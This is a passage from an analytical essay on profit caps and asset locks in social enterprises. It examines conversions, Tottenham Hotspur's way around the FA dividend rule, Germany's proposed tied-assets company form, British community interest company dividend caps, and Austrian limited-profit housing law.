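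This can happen at a young company with no reserves at all. In the risky company described earlier, a cap of 100 times left the social purpose an average of 90p for each £1 invested. If the investor later gets the cap removed, that 90p goes to the investor and the company receives nothing new. The investor might answer that nobody would have put in the £1 without expecting the cap to be removed. The original share price is one way to check this. Investors who paid as much as they would have for uncapped shares have received what they paid for, but those who got a discount for accepting the cap are paid a second time when it is removed.

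### Whether anyone loses

The simplest defence of a conversion, that the members own the organisation and may do what they like with it, is weak when membership changes over time. If 10,000 people belonged to the company in the example for all twenty years, each contributed £250 a year to its reserves and has a fair claim to £5,000. Somebody who joined a year before the vote contributed £250 but would receive the same £5,000, most of it contributed by people who had already left. The Building Societies Association, the lenders' trade body, made this objection in The CFO's *Retaining their mutual status*, accusing current members of taking reserves "built up over many previous generations". The defence is weaker still where taxpayers or donors supplied part of the money, as they did for most American nonprofits. It is just as weak for New York's limited-profit landlords, who could leave their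 programme and charge market rents on buildings that the public had helped to finance.

A charity can avoid the loss if the new owners pay it the full value of what it gives up. Jones argues that American law therefore allows conversions but requires a fair price and a fair process, in which trustees who are also buyers leave the negotiation to people with no financial interest. The money must stay in charitable use, and Consumer Reports' *Good as Gold* recommends that a new foundation hold it for the community. Blue Cross of California first planned to move 90% of its assets into a for-profit company without endowing a foundation, but it endowed two with $3.3bn when it converted. HealthNet valued itself at $104m. After the state rejected that figure and rivals began to bid, it gave a new foundation $300m in cash and 80% of the shares. By 1996 the foundation's assets were worth $800m to $900m.

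If the price is right, insiders can gain only through pay and cheap shares, so the self-interest argument depends heavily on valuation. Goddeeris and Weisbrod treat the true value of the assets as a key issue in conversions. That value is especially hard to determine for a total-return cap, because the charity is selling its claim to profits that may never come. Under the two estimates of venture returns in the previous section, the part above a cap of 100 is worth either 58p or 11p for each £1 invested. An honest valuer could defend either figure, so a board with a conflict of interest could choose the one that benefits its members.

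Officials may have conflicts of their own. Virginia's Blue Cross plan, Trigon, paid the state $175m for the right to convert. The money went to fill a gap in the education budget, and nobody had independently assessed whether it was enough. In *Stop the Looting of Charitable Assets*, an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Consumers Union complains of New York's "ravenous appetite for nonprofit funds". The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Representative Pete Stark was preparing a legislative remedy, a tax on managers' purchases of nonprofits at well below market value, which might have cost the HealthNet deal $148m.

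Defenders of conversion can also argue that a smaller share of a larger company is worth more. Suppose a charity owns all of a company worth £60m, and investors put in £90m for 60% of the shares. The charity's 40% is worth £60m, the same as before. If the new money then doubles the company's value from £150m to £300m, the charity's stake is worth £120m. OpenAI's foundation kept 26% of a company that, according to Bracy, might be valued at as much as $1tn. The argument is good if the company could not have grown without the investors' money. If it could have borrowed the money or funded its growth from profits, the charity gave up 60% of the shares unnecessarily. The investors may also have been willing to accept less than the board gave them, in which case the charity could end up richer but still have received less than it should have.

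### Which organisations should convert

If organisations convert because they need capital, those with thin reserves should be the keenest to do so, whereas if the motive is to get at the reserves, the richest should convert first. Cook and colleagues cite research on American mutual life insurers, which belong to their policyholders. Insurers with more free cash flow were more likely to demutualise, and those that did had significantly larger surpluses relative to their assets than other mutuals. This fits the self-interest view better, but it isn't conclusive, because investors are also more willing to buy shares in a strong insurer. However, according to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*, a British parliamentary group concluded in 2004 that the drive for new capital was the main cause of demutualisation.

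The self-interest view also implies that organisations should drop their limits soon after a change in the law makes their reserves accessible, and that proposals to convert should stop if the whole gain must go to charity. Organisations that convert for this reason may raise no new capital afterwards, and some may pay out part of their existing capital.

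## The view that caps last where the law protects them and the money is borrowed

A third explanation starts with the caps that have lasted. Austria's limited-profit housing associations still operate under theirs, although building homes takes far more capital than most social enterprises will ever raise. People who take this view doubt that a company's size or need for capital makes its cap bound to fail. They think caps fail where the people who would profit from removing them can easily do so, or where the company's capital is not borrowed.

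### Who can change the rule

A limit on profit can rest on anything from a founder's word to an act of parliament.

| Where the limit is written | Who must agree to a change | Whether they gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise | The directors | Often, through shares or pay |
| A contract between investors and the company | The investors and the directors | The investors do, and the directors may |
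| Articles that members can amend | The members, by 75% of votes cast in a British company | Yes, in proportion to their shares |
| Articles that need outside consent | The members and a regulator or other outsider | The members do, but the outsider usually does not |
| A statute | The legislature | Seldom personally, though owners can lobby it |

A contract protects a cap less than it seems to. Neither side can change it alone, but both have a reason to raise the cap, since the investors want higher returns and the directors want their money. The customers or beneficiaries who were supposed to get the profit above the cap usually haven't signed the contract, so they cannot object. OpenAI's partnership had better protection than most such contracts, because a nonprofit with its own claim on that profit also had to agree to any change.

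Articles of association can be just as weak. In the earlier example of a company with £50m of reserves, a shareholder with 26% of the votes could block the removal of the restrictions, but would give up £13m by doing so. Shareholders in German firms that adopt an asset lock can also pass a resolution to lift it, according to taz's *Neue Unternehmensform*.

When loosening a cap requires outside consent, someone who will not receive the money has a say in the decision. That person may still favour the change for other reasons, as the British regulator did when it abolished the per-share cap to attract investors to community interest companies.

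A statutory cap covers every company of a given type, so a company that needs money cannot vote to exempt itself. Legislators who want to loosen the cap also have to do so in public. But the statute must also stop companies from escaping the cap by converting to another legal form, moving abroad or winding up.

### How Tottenham Hotspur avoided the limit

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. Rule 34 of the Football Association (FA), which governs English football, once limited the dividends that clubs could pay. According to the Morning Star, a British newspaper, the FA relaxed the rule in 1981 by allowing full-time directors to draw salaries and raising the limit on dividends from 5% to 15%. The exact percentages made little difference to what happened next.

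Irving Scholar bought control of the London club Tottenham Hotspur in November 1982, when it was £4m in debt, according to a timeline in The Independent's *Football*. Thompson's *Tottenham Hotspur PLC* (1986) dates the full stock market listing to October 1983. Investors bought shares in Tottenham Hotspur plc, a holding company that owned the club. Rule 34 applied to clubs, so it did not cover the holding company.

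A parent company can earn money from shops and other businesses it owns directly, by charging a club for services, or by selling its shares in the club. None of this income is a dividend from the club, and the FA's rule did not limit what the parent paid its own shareholders. Some years later, Shepherd reported in The Independent that the holding company was making a special interim payment of 3p.

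On paper the FA had a good deal of control. It has required clubs to include set provisions in their articles, among them a rule that any surplus on winding-up must first repay what members paid for their shares. It has also required clubs to obtain its written approval at least 14 days before altering their articles. But approving a club's articles gives the FA no say over those of the club's parent. *Follow the Money*, a collection of articles on football by Conn, Thompson and colleagues, includes David Conn's account of asking the FA why it had allowed the holding company. The FA replied that it "hadn't been an issue". Conn thinks the FA had lost confidence in its ability to govern the modern game.

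The FA was also poorly placed to protect the dividend limit because its members include clubs. Under its *Rules of the Association* for the 2006–07 season, 75% of the shareholders present and voting could amend the rules, so clubs that would benefit from a looser limit could have a say in loosening it. Walters and Hamil (2013) find that financial regulation of football clubs fails where regulators lack leverage and the government is unwilling to legislate. Their finding is about club finances in general, but it fits the dividend rule well.

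Why football clubs floated is still disputed. *Football in the digital age* (Hamil, Michie and colleagues, 2000) reports the argument that only a public company could finance the rebuilding of stadiums, and the reply that owners often used flotation to cash in. Tottenham's debts fit the first explanation, but a new owner had bought the club less than a year before the listing, which fits the second. Either way, the limit could not stop the flotation because it did not cover the company whose shares investors were buying.

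### Debt and a small capped cushion

A lender never receives more than the loan and its interest, however well the borrower does. If the borrower owes D and its assets are worth V, the lender receives min(V, D), which has the same form as the capped investor's min(X, C). Lenders accept this because they have first claim on the borrower's income and can often seize and sell collateral if the borrower does not pay. A company that borrows most of its money therefore needs only a few shareholders who will accept a cap.

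Suppose a housing company needs £100m to build flats that will earn £6m a year after running costs. It borrows £90m at 5% and raises £10m from shareholders, whose dividends are capped at 8% of paid-up value. Interest takes £4.5m and the full dividend takes £0.8m, leaving £0.7m for the company. If shareholders had supplied the whole £100m, an 8% dividend would have cost £8m, more than the flats earn.

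The company can also grow without new shareholders. If it saves its £0.7m a year, it will have another £10m after a little over fourteen years, ignoring interest, and can borrow £90m for a second project of the same size.

Without the cap, the shareholders would receive the remaining £1.5m, or 15% a year. They also bear the first loss, so a fall of one tenth in the value of the flats would wipe out their £10m. Few ordinary investors would take that risk for 8%, but the company needs only £10m from investors with another reason to invest, such as a city, an employer whose staff need homes, or owners who receive tax relief in return, as in Austria. Some cooperatives add to the capital that absorbs losses by issuing preferred shares, which usually pay a fixed dividend and carry few or no votes.

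A research venture might need the same £100m for salaries and experiments. It has a 10% chance of producing something worth £1.5bn and a 90% chance of producing nothing. Its average return of £150m makes it a reasonable investment, but not for a lender. Ignoring interest for the passage of time, lenders of £90m break even if

(1 − f) × R + f × S = £90m,

where f is the chance of failure, R is the repayment due if the project succeeds, and S is what the lenders recover by selling the assets if it fails.

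| | Flats | Research venture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 5% | 90% |
| Recovered after failure | £80m | nil |
| Repayment needed to break even | £90.5m | £900m |

The risk of failure adds about £0.5m to the landlord's debt and £810m to the venture's. A £900m claim that pays out one time in ten is a loan only in name, and works much like a share whose total return is capped at ten times the investment. The venture would also have no income to pay interest in the meantime.

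Debt can be dangerous for a landlord too. If the interest rate in the example rose above about 6.7%, the flats would no longer earn enough to pay the lenders. The company might then have to ask investors for rescue money, and they could demand an end to the cap in return. Long-term loans at fixed rates reduce this danger, so a capped landlord depends heavily on lenders willing to offer them.

### A lock that members could never lift

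Campaigners in Germany want a company form with an asset lock that no shareholder could remove. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum's *Einführung einer neuen Rechtsform, einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2024) presents entrepreneurs as trustees, who run a company but do not treat it as personal wealth. Some German firms already approximate such a lock through a foundation that holds a "golden share", which carries a veto. In their motion *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (2026), Beck, Tesfaiesus and other Green members of the Bundestag complain that these arrangements are expensive, legally uncertain and practical mostly for large companies.

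The governing parties promised a new company form in their coalition agreement. BMJV and BMF's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), a framework paper from the justice and finance ministries, describes how this "company with tied assets" would work. The company could never distribute its profits. Members could not lift the asset lock by amending the articles or converting the company into another German form. The ministries want to allow conversion into another European Union country's form only if that form has a comparable lock. Members who left would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, any surplus would go to another company of the same kind or to the treasury. A cooperative auditing association would check that the company kept to the lock.

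The ministries want to prevent anyone's interest in profit from influencing the company's decisions. Critics of conversions have the same concern about insiders, and the form would address it by leaving insiders nothing to gain. It would also block the route Tottenham took. Membership would be personal, and Haufe's *Rahmenkonzept zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen (GmgV)* explains that nobody could buy shares, so a holding company would have nothing to acquire.

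The ban also covers finance. Directors could not receive bonuses linked to profit, lenders could not receive interest that rises with profit, and other interest could not exceed the usual rate. The company would have to grow on retained profit, ordinary loans and contributions on which members earn nothing. Those terms could work for a landlord with enough retained profit or donated capital to absorb losses, but not for the research venture, because no usual rate of interest would compensate a lender for a 90% chance of losing everything.

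Beck and colleagues want the government to allow profit-linked loans, arguing that the lock is safe as long as investors have no votes. This would make the form more useful to start-ups, but a lender entitled to 90% of the profits would leave very little for the lock to protect, even without a vote. Britain's compromise for CICs, a 20% ceiling on such interest, would be one way to limit this.

The new form was still a plan in late 2026. When the two ministers presented their paper, the rest of the government had not yet agreed to it, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor*. The ministries planned to consult the German states and trade associations before drafting a bill. Beck and colleagues were still calling for a bill in July, and when the succession consultant Thorsten Luber criticised the form in November, in the press release *Neue Rechtsform für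 Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), he still described it as a government plan. The delay does not mean that the government has given up, but the previous coalition had similar plans and did not carry them out, according to PwC Deutschland's *Update zur Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

### Later parliaments and entrenched managers

A later parliament can change any ordinary statute. The German ministries can propose a lock that members could never lift, but a future Bundestag could still lift it. The British Parliament did much the same to building societies' reserves in 1986.

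Such changes can also come as part of a broader reform. In October 2026 the Bundestag debated a separate bill on cooperatives. *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) describes it mainly as a measure to make cooperatives more digital, though it also deals with members who join as investors. In *Neues Genossenschaftsgesetz*, written for a network of members of Berlin housing cooperatives, Piening (2026) argues that the bill's wording on "indirect" support for members gives investors more scope, with consequences nobody can yet foresee. The government wants the bill to make clear that investing capital is not by itself a permissible purpose for a cooperative.

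Supporters of the third view can reply that passing a law is slower and more public than holding a shareholder vote. That is an advantage, but a single law can remove the limit from every company at once.

A lock that protects a company from its owners may also protect bad managers. In an ordinary company, an investor who believes the managers are wasting £2m a year can buy the shares, replace the managers and keep the gain. Nobody could do this with a German tied-assets company, where new members would need the company's consent and could take no profit. In *„Verantwortungseigentum“ als Rechtsform für Unternehmen?*, a paper published by the think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, Eilfort (2026) warns of petrification, tax avoidance and bureaucracy. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) raises the related concern that the form would make it harder for a business to reach its "best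 owner" (*Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026).

The ministries anticipate part of this problem. They want employees to have a substantial say, and they are considering requiring companies to have a public or sustainable purpose so that they do not exist merely for their own sake. Beck and colleagues oppose this requirement because it would exclude too many businesses. But if a company has neither a required purpose nor a cooperative's duty to serve its members, it is hard to say what standard anyone could use to judge that its managers had failed.

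Supporters largely have to accept the objection that debt does not suit risky ventures. Their view explains how a landlord can keep its cap, but it offers the research venture little except grants, donations or a very high cap. For companies of that kind, it matches the view that risk capital needs large gains.

### Where caps should hold

If the third view is right, a cap that the owners can lift should be less likely to last than one they cannot, even when the two companies have equally steady incomes. The need for risk capital would not explain this difference, because neither company needs any. A cap should also survive a large expansion if lenders supply most of the money. It should come under pressure when cheap loans run out or the law changes, even if the company has no new project to finance.

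If this view is right, risky companies under a strict statutory lock should stay small, or their investors should look for a way around it, as Tottenham's did with a much weaker rule. The view would be weaker if a company without collateral raised billions in capped shares and kept the cap, or if a landlord with cheap loans and firm legal protection lost its cap. Housing is the fairest comparison because landlords in different countries do much the same business under very different laws.

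## Community interest companies: did the dividend cap keep investors away?

Britain's community interest companies (CICs) are a rare case in which an official loosened a cap on dividends per share to attract outside capital, checked whether it had worked, and loosened it again. The asset lock and the 35% limit on total dividends stayed in place throughout, which makes the effect of the per-share cap easier to isolate.

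### Three kinds of company

Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in 2004, and the first ones registered in the summer of 2005. A CIC must pass the community interest test, which it does if a reasonable person might think it carries on its activities for the benefit of the community. Political campaigning does not count. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies decides whether a company passes, and can intervene if it later stops passing. The Regulator's small office in Cardiff works alongside Companies House, the national company registry. Directors must publish a yearly report on what the company did for the community, whom it consulted, and what it paid in dividends and directors' fees.

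CICs get little from the state in return for accepting limits. They pay corporation tax and cannot claim Gift Aid, the tax refund that charities receive on donations. An Austrian housing association accepts its limits in exchange for tax exemption and cheap loans, whereas the founder of a CIC mainly gets a label that may win the trust of customers and funders.

Most CICs have no shareholders. Of the 8,666 CICs the CIC Regulator counted in November 2013, 78% were limited by guarantee, a form whose members promise a small sum if the company fails but own no shares and receive no dividends. Another 10% had shares but could pay dividends only to asset-locked bodies, such as a parent charity. Those dividends were uncapped because the money stayed under an asset lock. The remaining 1,107 companies, about one in eight, could pay dividends to private shareholders. The dividend caps affected only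 these companies, but the cap on profit-linked interest applied to every CIC.

### How the caps changed

| In force from | Yearly dividend per share, as a percentage of paid-up value | All dividends together, as a percentage of distributable profits | Yearly interest on profit-linked debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Base rate plus 5 points | 35% | Base rate plus 4 points |
| 2010 | 20% | 35% | 10% |
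| October 2014 | No limit | 35% | 20% |

The government wanted the double cap on dividends to protect community assets, prevent excessive returns, and keep shareholders' interests close to those of everyone else involved in the company. But the per-share cap was five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, so it fell when the rate did. In July 2005 the base rate was 4.75%, and a share could pay up to 9.75%. After the Bank cut the rate to 0.5% in March 2009, the limit fell to 5.5%. Banks were then lending cautiously, so the cap was tightest when many companies most needed other investors.

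The original interest cap reflected a Bank of England finding that banks typically charged organisations like CICs two to four percentage points over base rate for loans and overdrafts. It allowed lenders hardly any more than banks earned on ordinary loans, even though a lender whose interest depends on the company's success takes much more risk.

Sara Burgess, Regulator since 2007, consulted on the caps in 2009 and concluded that they were too complicated and too strict. Community interest companies were still new, so she raised the caps instead of removing them. The limit for newly issued shares rose from 5.5% to 20%. Older shares kept the old formula, because *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* fixed each share's cap when the share was issued.

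Burgess could change the level of a cap with a minister's approval, but she could not abolish one. After a second consultation in 2013, the government therefore drafted *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* (2014), which both Houses of Parliament approved. The regulations removed the per-share cap from every dividend declared on or after 1 October 2014, so existing shareholders benefited without putting in more money. The 2010 change had benefited only people who bought new shares.

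### What each change was worth

The 2013 response to the consultation gives the example of a company with four founding directors, each of whom holds a single £1 share. The company makes distributable profits of £2,858, so the aggregate cap allows it to pay £1,000 in dividends. The CIC Regulator calculated that each director would receive only 40p, but that figure assumes a hypothetical per-share cap of 40%. The actual rules gave these results, leaving aside any unused allowance from earlier years:

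| Rules | Dividend to each director | Total dividends | Paid-up capital needed to pay out the full £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, base rate 4.75% | 9.75p | 39p | £10,256 |
| 2005 rules in late 2009, base rate 0.5% | 5.5p | 22p | £18,182 |
| 2010 | 20p | 80p | £5,000 |
| Since October 2014 | £250 | £1,000 | Any amount |

Until 2014 a company could also carry forward unused dividend allowance for up to four years. Under the 2010 rules, a director who had received no dividends for four years could therefore have received £1 in the fifth, still far less than £250.

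The directors in this example are not typical investors. They have put in £4 between them, and a dividend of £250 on a £1 share is a return of 25,000%. They want a reward for their unpaid work in the early years, which several respondents to the consultation called "sweat equity". That may be reasonable, but rewarding directors for their work is different from raising outside capital. Someone who had bought £5,000 of shares in the same company could already have received the full £1,000 under the 2010 rules, so abolishing the cap would not have increased their dividend.

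As in the £1m company described earlier, the 20% cap restricted dividends only when yearly profits exceeded about 57% of paid-up capital, and few young companies are that profitable. The 5.5% cap of late 2009 took effect once profits passed about 16% of paid-up capital, which a healthy small business might well achieve. Raising the cap in 2010 therefore did more for ordinary outside investors' dividends than removing it in 2014.

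The 2014 reform was more valuable to investors who hoped to sell their shares. Suppose investors paid £10,000 for all the shares of a CIC that now has distributable profits of £20,000 a year, and a buyer wants a yearly return of 10%. With dividends capped at 5.5% of paid-up value, the shares pay £550 a year and the buyer would offer £5,500, less than the investors paid. The 20% cap raises the dividend to £2,000 and the price to £20,000. With only the aggregate cap of 35% of distributable profits, the dividend is £7,000 and the price is £70,000, which is seven times what the investors paid, rather than twice.

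In an ordinary company that paid out all its profits, the same shares would sell for £200,000. The CIC may buy back shares only at their paid-up value, a rule the 2014 reform did not change, so investors who want more than that still have to find a private buyer. People who think risk capital needs large gains could fairly argue that even the looser rules are far less attractive than those of an ordinary company.

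Suppose a CIC owes £140,000 and has agreed to pay a quarter of its turnover as interest. In late 2009, profit-linked interest on a new agreement was capped at 4.5% of the debt, or £6,300 a year, which the company would have reached at a turnover of about £25,000. Under the 10% cap, interest could rise until turnover reached £56,000, and under the 20% cap until it reached £112,000. Each loan keeps the cap that applied when the parties signed it, so the 2014 increase helped only lenders making new loans.

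### Who asked for the change

The 2013 consultation ran jointly with a Treasury consultation on a new tax relief for social investment. It drew 81 responses, 38 of which answered the Regulator's four questions about the caps. These came from 12 professional bodies, nine representative bodies, seven funding organisations, six CICs, two public authorities and two individuals.

| Question | For loosening | Against | No view |
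|---|---|---|---|
| Is the double cap on dividends too cumbersome? | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| Should the dividend caps change? | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Should dividends stop depending on paid-up value? | 21 | 7 | 10 |
| Should the interest cap rise or disappear? | 17 | 10 | 11 |

Funders, investment bodies and CICs were prominent among the supporters of looser dividend rules. One fund manager had never invested in a CIC and was "very unlikely to do so if the current restrictions remain". Cooperatives and organisations close to them were prominent among the opponents. They worried that CICs would come to resemble ordinary companies, and that profit-seeking owners would "look for other ways to undermine the asset lock". One respondent thought donations would fall if the caps were removed, as Hansmann's theory of donors' trust would predict.

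The consultation drew only 38 responses, six of them from CICs, at a time when the register held more than 8,000 companies. Fund managers could also say that better terms would lead to more investment without having to commit any money. Burgess did have wider evidence from the CIC Association, which had invited 7,085 CICs to complete a survey in late 2012. Its report recommended ending the link to paid-up value and doubling the interest cap to 20%. Even so, the evidence was mostly opinion about what investors might do.

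Some respondents doubted that the caps were the main problem. One agreed that they were burdensome but thought the lack of a tax incentive discouraged investors more. Another saw little evidence that the aggregate cap, with or without the per-share cap, prevented private investment. Others wanted more research into funders' attitudes before any change. Members of Burgess's advisory group, the Technical Panel, also wanted to better understand what influences investors.

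Burgess rejected the boldest proposals. Three respondents wanted the aggregate cap raised to as much as 49%, but she kept the 35% limit because she regarded it as an integral part of the asset lock. She also refused to abolish the interest cap, because a company desperate for a loan might agree to a rate that would drain its assets once it became successful.

*Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2013/2014* (CIC Regulator, 2014) defended the decision not to raise the dividend cap to 49% of profit, arguing that very few ordinary companies would ever pay out that much. This comparison understates what CIC investors give up, because shareholders in an ordinary company still own the profit it retains, while CIC shareholders do not.

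### Evidence that something else was wrong

The per-share cap was probably not the main obstacle. Burgess reported that the large increase in the cap in 2010 did not persuade more founders to choose a company with shares. The proportion of CICs limited by shares had changed little in eight years and remained below 25%. It may even have been falling, from 23% in March 2013 (1,762 of 7,670 companies) to 22% in March 2014 (2,020 of 9,177).

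Burgess said the increase failed because it left the real problems in place. Companies still had to calculate two caps, and a new buyer's dividends still depended on what the first owner had paid for the share. That explanation is possible, and three years of a weak economy are not a very good test of a reform. But investors who had stayed away because dividends were too low should have responded to a cap almost four times as high, so the result is evidence against the claim that the cap deterred investors by keeping dividends too low.

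She also noted that more than 95% of ordinary companies are limited by shares, and took the contrast with CICs as a sign that the capped form was unattractive. The comparison is weak because many CICs are small community organisations that rely on grants, contracts and volunteers. Active Youth NI, an example in the *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025), runs physical activities for children in Northern Ireland. It earns about 70% of its income from services and gets the rest from grants. A company like this would have no reason to issue shares even if there were no limits on dividends.

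Burgess wrote in 2013 that very few CICs had ever declared a dividend, and that nearly all of those had got the amount wrong. The errors are good evidence that the rules were too complicated, especially for small companies without a finance department, but not that the rules kept investors away.

It is harder to tell why so few CICs pay dividends. Most seem to have no profit to distribute or prefer to reinvest it, so the caps don't restrict them. But the founders who most wanted to pay dividends may have registered ordinary companies instead because of the caps, in which case they wouldn't appear in the Regulator's figures. Several respondents said they knew of such founders, though the consultation didn't establish how many there were.

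Burgess, the CIC Regulator, came close to conceding that the level of the cap was not the obstacle to investment when she wrote in the 2013–14 annual report that the 20% cap "was set deliberately high and in fact is irrelevant". If so, the case for abolishing the cap must rest on the complexity of the rules and the difficulty of selling shares.

CIC shares were hard to sell partly because of a misunderstanding. One respondent reported that many founders, investors and advisers believed nobody could sell a CIC share for more than its paid-up value. The law had never prohibited this, although the dividend cap did limit what a buyer would sensibly pay. Mike Deacon, a finance consultant on the Technical Panel, complained in the same annual report that many lenders and investors did not know what a CIC was. Clearer guidance might have resolved some of this confusion without any change to the caps.

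The argument that the caps caused companies to fail was weaker still. Burgess said the per-share cap contributed to the high failure rate, when close to 1,000 CICs a year were closing, but seven in eight CICs were not subject to the dividend caps. According to the 2013–14 report, 36% of CICs cited access to finance as the key reason for failure, but finance includes grants and ordinary loans as well as shares. Many of the companies that closed had never traded. Nearly half closed within two years, and in 70% of those cases Companies House had struck them off for failing to file documents.

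### After the cap went

Burgess hoped that abolition would make the CIC "the model of choice" for social entrepreneurs and that more of them would issue shares. The Regulator's later figures are totals for the whole register and do not separate companies with shares from those without, so they cannot show how much money investors put in after 2014. They are enough to test the broader hope that more people would choose the form and fewer companies would fail.

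| Year to March | New CICs | Closures | On the register at year end | Closures as a share of the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,296 | 372 | 3,572 | 10.4% |
| 2014 | 2,494 | 976 | 9,177 | 10.6% |
| 2015 | 2,569 | 1,104 | 10,639 | 10.4% |
| 2016 | 2,727 | 1,433 | 11,922 | 12.0% |
| 2017 | 2,812 | 1,665 | 13,055 | 12.8% |
| 2018 | 2,844 | 1,631 | 14,254 | 11.4% |
| 2019 | 3,217 | 1,711 | 15,729 | 10.9% |
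| 2020 | 5,106 | 1,894 | 18,904 | 10.0% |
| 2025 | 8,376 | 3,832 | 37,081 | 10.3% |

The number of new CICs a year rose by 92% in the four years before the reform, but by only 14% in the four years after it. The closure rate also rose for a while after the reform. The rapid growth that has since brought the register to 37,081 companies began in 2019–20, about five years after the cap ended, so the reform is unlikely to have caused it.

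These totals also roughly limit how much registrations of share companies could have grown. If about a fifth of the new CICs in 2013–14 had shares, there were roughly 500 of them. Doubling that number would have meant another 500 new companies a year, but by 2017–18 the yearly number of new CICs of all kinds had risen by only 350. Registrations of share companies could have doubled only if fewer founders were choosing the guarantee form. A few companies might still have raised large sums from investors, which registration counts would not show.

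Even good figures on investment would be hard to interpret. The new tax relief began in April 2014, six months before the per-share cap ended, so either change could have caused any increase in investment. The reform also made dividends harder to trace, because a company's annual report no longer has to list the previous four years' dividends.

The history undermines the specific claim that the per-share cap kept investors out, but weak growth after 2014 would not prove that investors are indifferent to caps. Under the aggregate cap alone, the shares in the earlier example were still worth only 35% as much as those of an ordinary company, so a supporter of the capital explanation could argue that the reform was too small to attract risk capital.

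Self-interest only partly explains the change. Founders gained from it, and CICs were among its strongest supporters. Because abolition applied to existing shares, a director with a £1 share could receive far larger dividends without investing more money. But a regulator, a minister and Parliament made the decision, and they did not receive the dividends. The sums were probably also small, since so few companies paid dividends.

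The asset lock and the aggregate dividend cap, which protect most of the money, both survived. The asset lock was never up for negotiation, and the official who could have raised the aggregate cap chose not to. She did recommend abolishing the per-share cap, because she believed that this would bring in investors.

### Supervision since the reform

Burgess argued that the annual reports, the asset lock and "light touch" regulation protected the community better than the per-share cap did. Members of the Technical Panel feared that looser rules would attract people to the form for the wrong reasons, and they wanted assurances that her office could deal with such people. She promised that it would have enough resources.

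The office's spending rose from £285,000 in 2013–14 to £380,212 in 2024–25, while the number of registered companies quadrupled, so spending per company fell from about £31 to £10, without adjusting for inflation. In 2024–25 the office collected £473,670 in fees, about £93,000 more than it spent.

Complaints fell over the same period from 78 to 36 a year, or from 8.5 to about one for every thousand companies. None of the 36 concerned the transfer of assets, and the CIC Regulator opened no formal investigation that year. The low numbers may mean that almost all CICs obey the rules, or that few people know where to complain. The Fundraising Regulator, which handles complaints about charitable fundraising, received 73 about CICs in the year to August 2025, about twice as many as the CIC Regulator.

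*We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) supports the second interpretation. Preston notes that earlier annual reports also recorded no investigations, and that other authorities have prosecuted CICs for collecting money in the street without a licence. He quotes David Dawes, a former board member of the trade body Social Enterprise UK, who said the Regulator had "misinterpreted light-touch as not getting involved at all". The fundraising cases have little bearing on dividends or asset transfers, so they don't show that companies have broken the lock, but they do suggest that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance.

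In March 2025 the government proposed merging the Regulator's office into Companies House, as Martin (2025) reported in *Proposal to merge Community Interest Companies regulator with Companies House*. Two months later the business minister Justin Madders (2025) confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Companies House*, that the government intended to integrate the Regulator's functions fully but expected no direct savings. Andy King, the chief executive of Companies House, also became Regulator in February 2026, and in May Preston could still find little information about what the merger would involve.

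The merger itself would not change the 35% cap or the asset lock, because both are set in legislation. Someone would still have to check that companies comply, and King's main job is to oversee a register of more than five million businesses.

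## Limited-profit housing in Austria, Germany and New York: can capped companies build on a large scale?

Landlords accepted caps on their dividends long before Britain created the community interest company. From the 1840s, London's "model dwelling companies" built flats for working families and offered shareholders about 5% a year. The 1845 royal charter of the Metropolitan Association for Improving the Dwellings of the Industrious Classes limited its dividends to 5%, and the Improved Industrial Dwellings Company, founded in 1863, aimed for the same return. British government debt paid a little over 3% at the time, so investors who thought the rents were safe were easy to persuade.

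From 1866 the companies could also borrow from a public loans board at around 4%, but shareholders still supplied much of the money. Few wealthy people wanted to put large sums into capped shares, and sites in central London were expensive. The companies housed only a small part of the city's working population, and councils overtook them after the First World War. Limited-profit landlords that came later kept the capped dividend but borrowed most of the money they needed.

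### How Austrian law limits rents and dividends

About 660,000 Austrian households, 17% of the total, rent from a limited-profit housing association. According to *The system of limited-profit housing in Austria*, a working paper from the research network CIRIEC, 98 of the 185 associations are cooperatives and 87 are companies with share capital. The oldest began as self-help cooperatives or were set up by public authorities or by factory owners who needed homes for their workers.

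The Limited-Profit Housing Act of 1979 regulates what tenants pay as well as what owners receive. Under section 13, which the legal database JUSLINE reproduces, an association may charge neither more nor less than it needs to cover its costs and build up proper reserves. It calculates the rent separately for each building and cannot make the tenants of one building pay for another. The rent covers loan repayments and interest, any ground rent, maintenance and a fixed sum for administration. The association may add up to 2% for risks such as empty flats. If it does not spend the money it collects for repairs within 20 years, it must return it to the tenants with interest.

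The association earns most of its surplus from two parts of the rent that go beyond its actual costs. It can charge interest on its own money invested in the building, and it can keep charging a "base rent" after it has repaid the loans.

Section 10 limits how much of that surplus the owners can take. Under the text in JUSLINE's *Art. 1 § 10 WGG Vermögensrechtliche Behandlung der Mitglieder*, the total dividend may not exceed a set percentage of the capital that the owners have paid in. The same percentage limits the interest that tenants pay on the association's own money. The yearly maximum is

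K × min[5%, max(3.5%, y − 1%)],

where K is the paid-up capital and y is the average yield on Austrian federal bonds in the previous calendar year. The rate stays at 3.5% until bonds yield more than 4.5%, and stops rising once they yield 6%. It was 3.5% throughout the period from 2004 to 2025, well below the lowest level that Britain's per-share cap ever reached.

An association in company form needs at least €3m of share capital. With that minimum and a 3.5% cap on returns, its shareholders can together receive at most €105,000 a year, whether the surplus is €200,000 or €20m.

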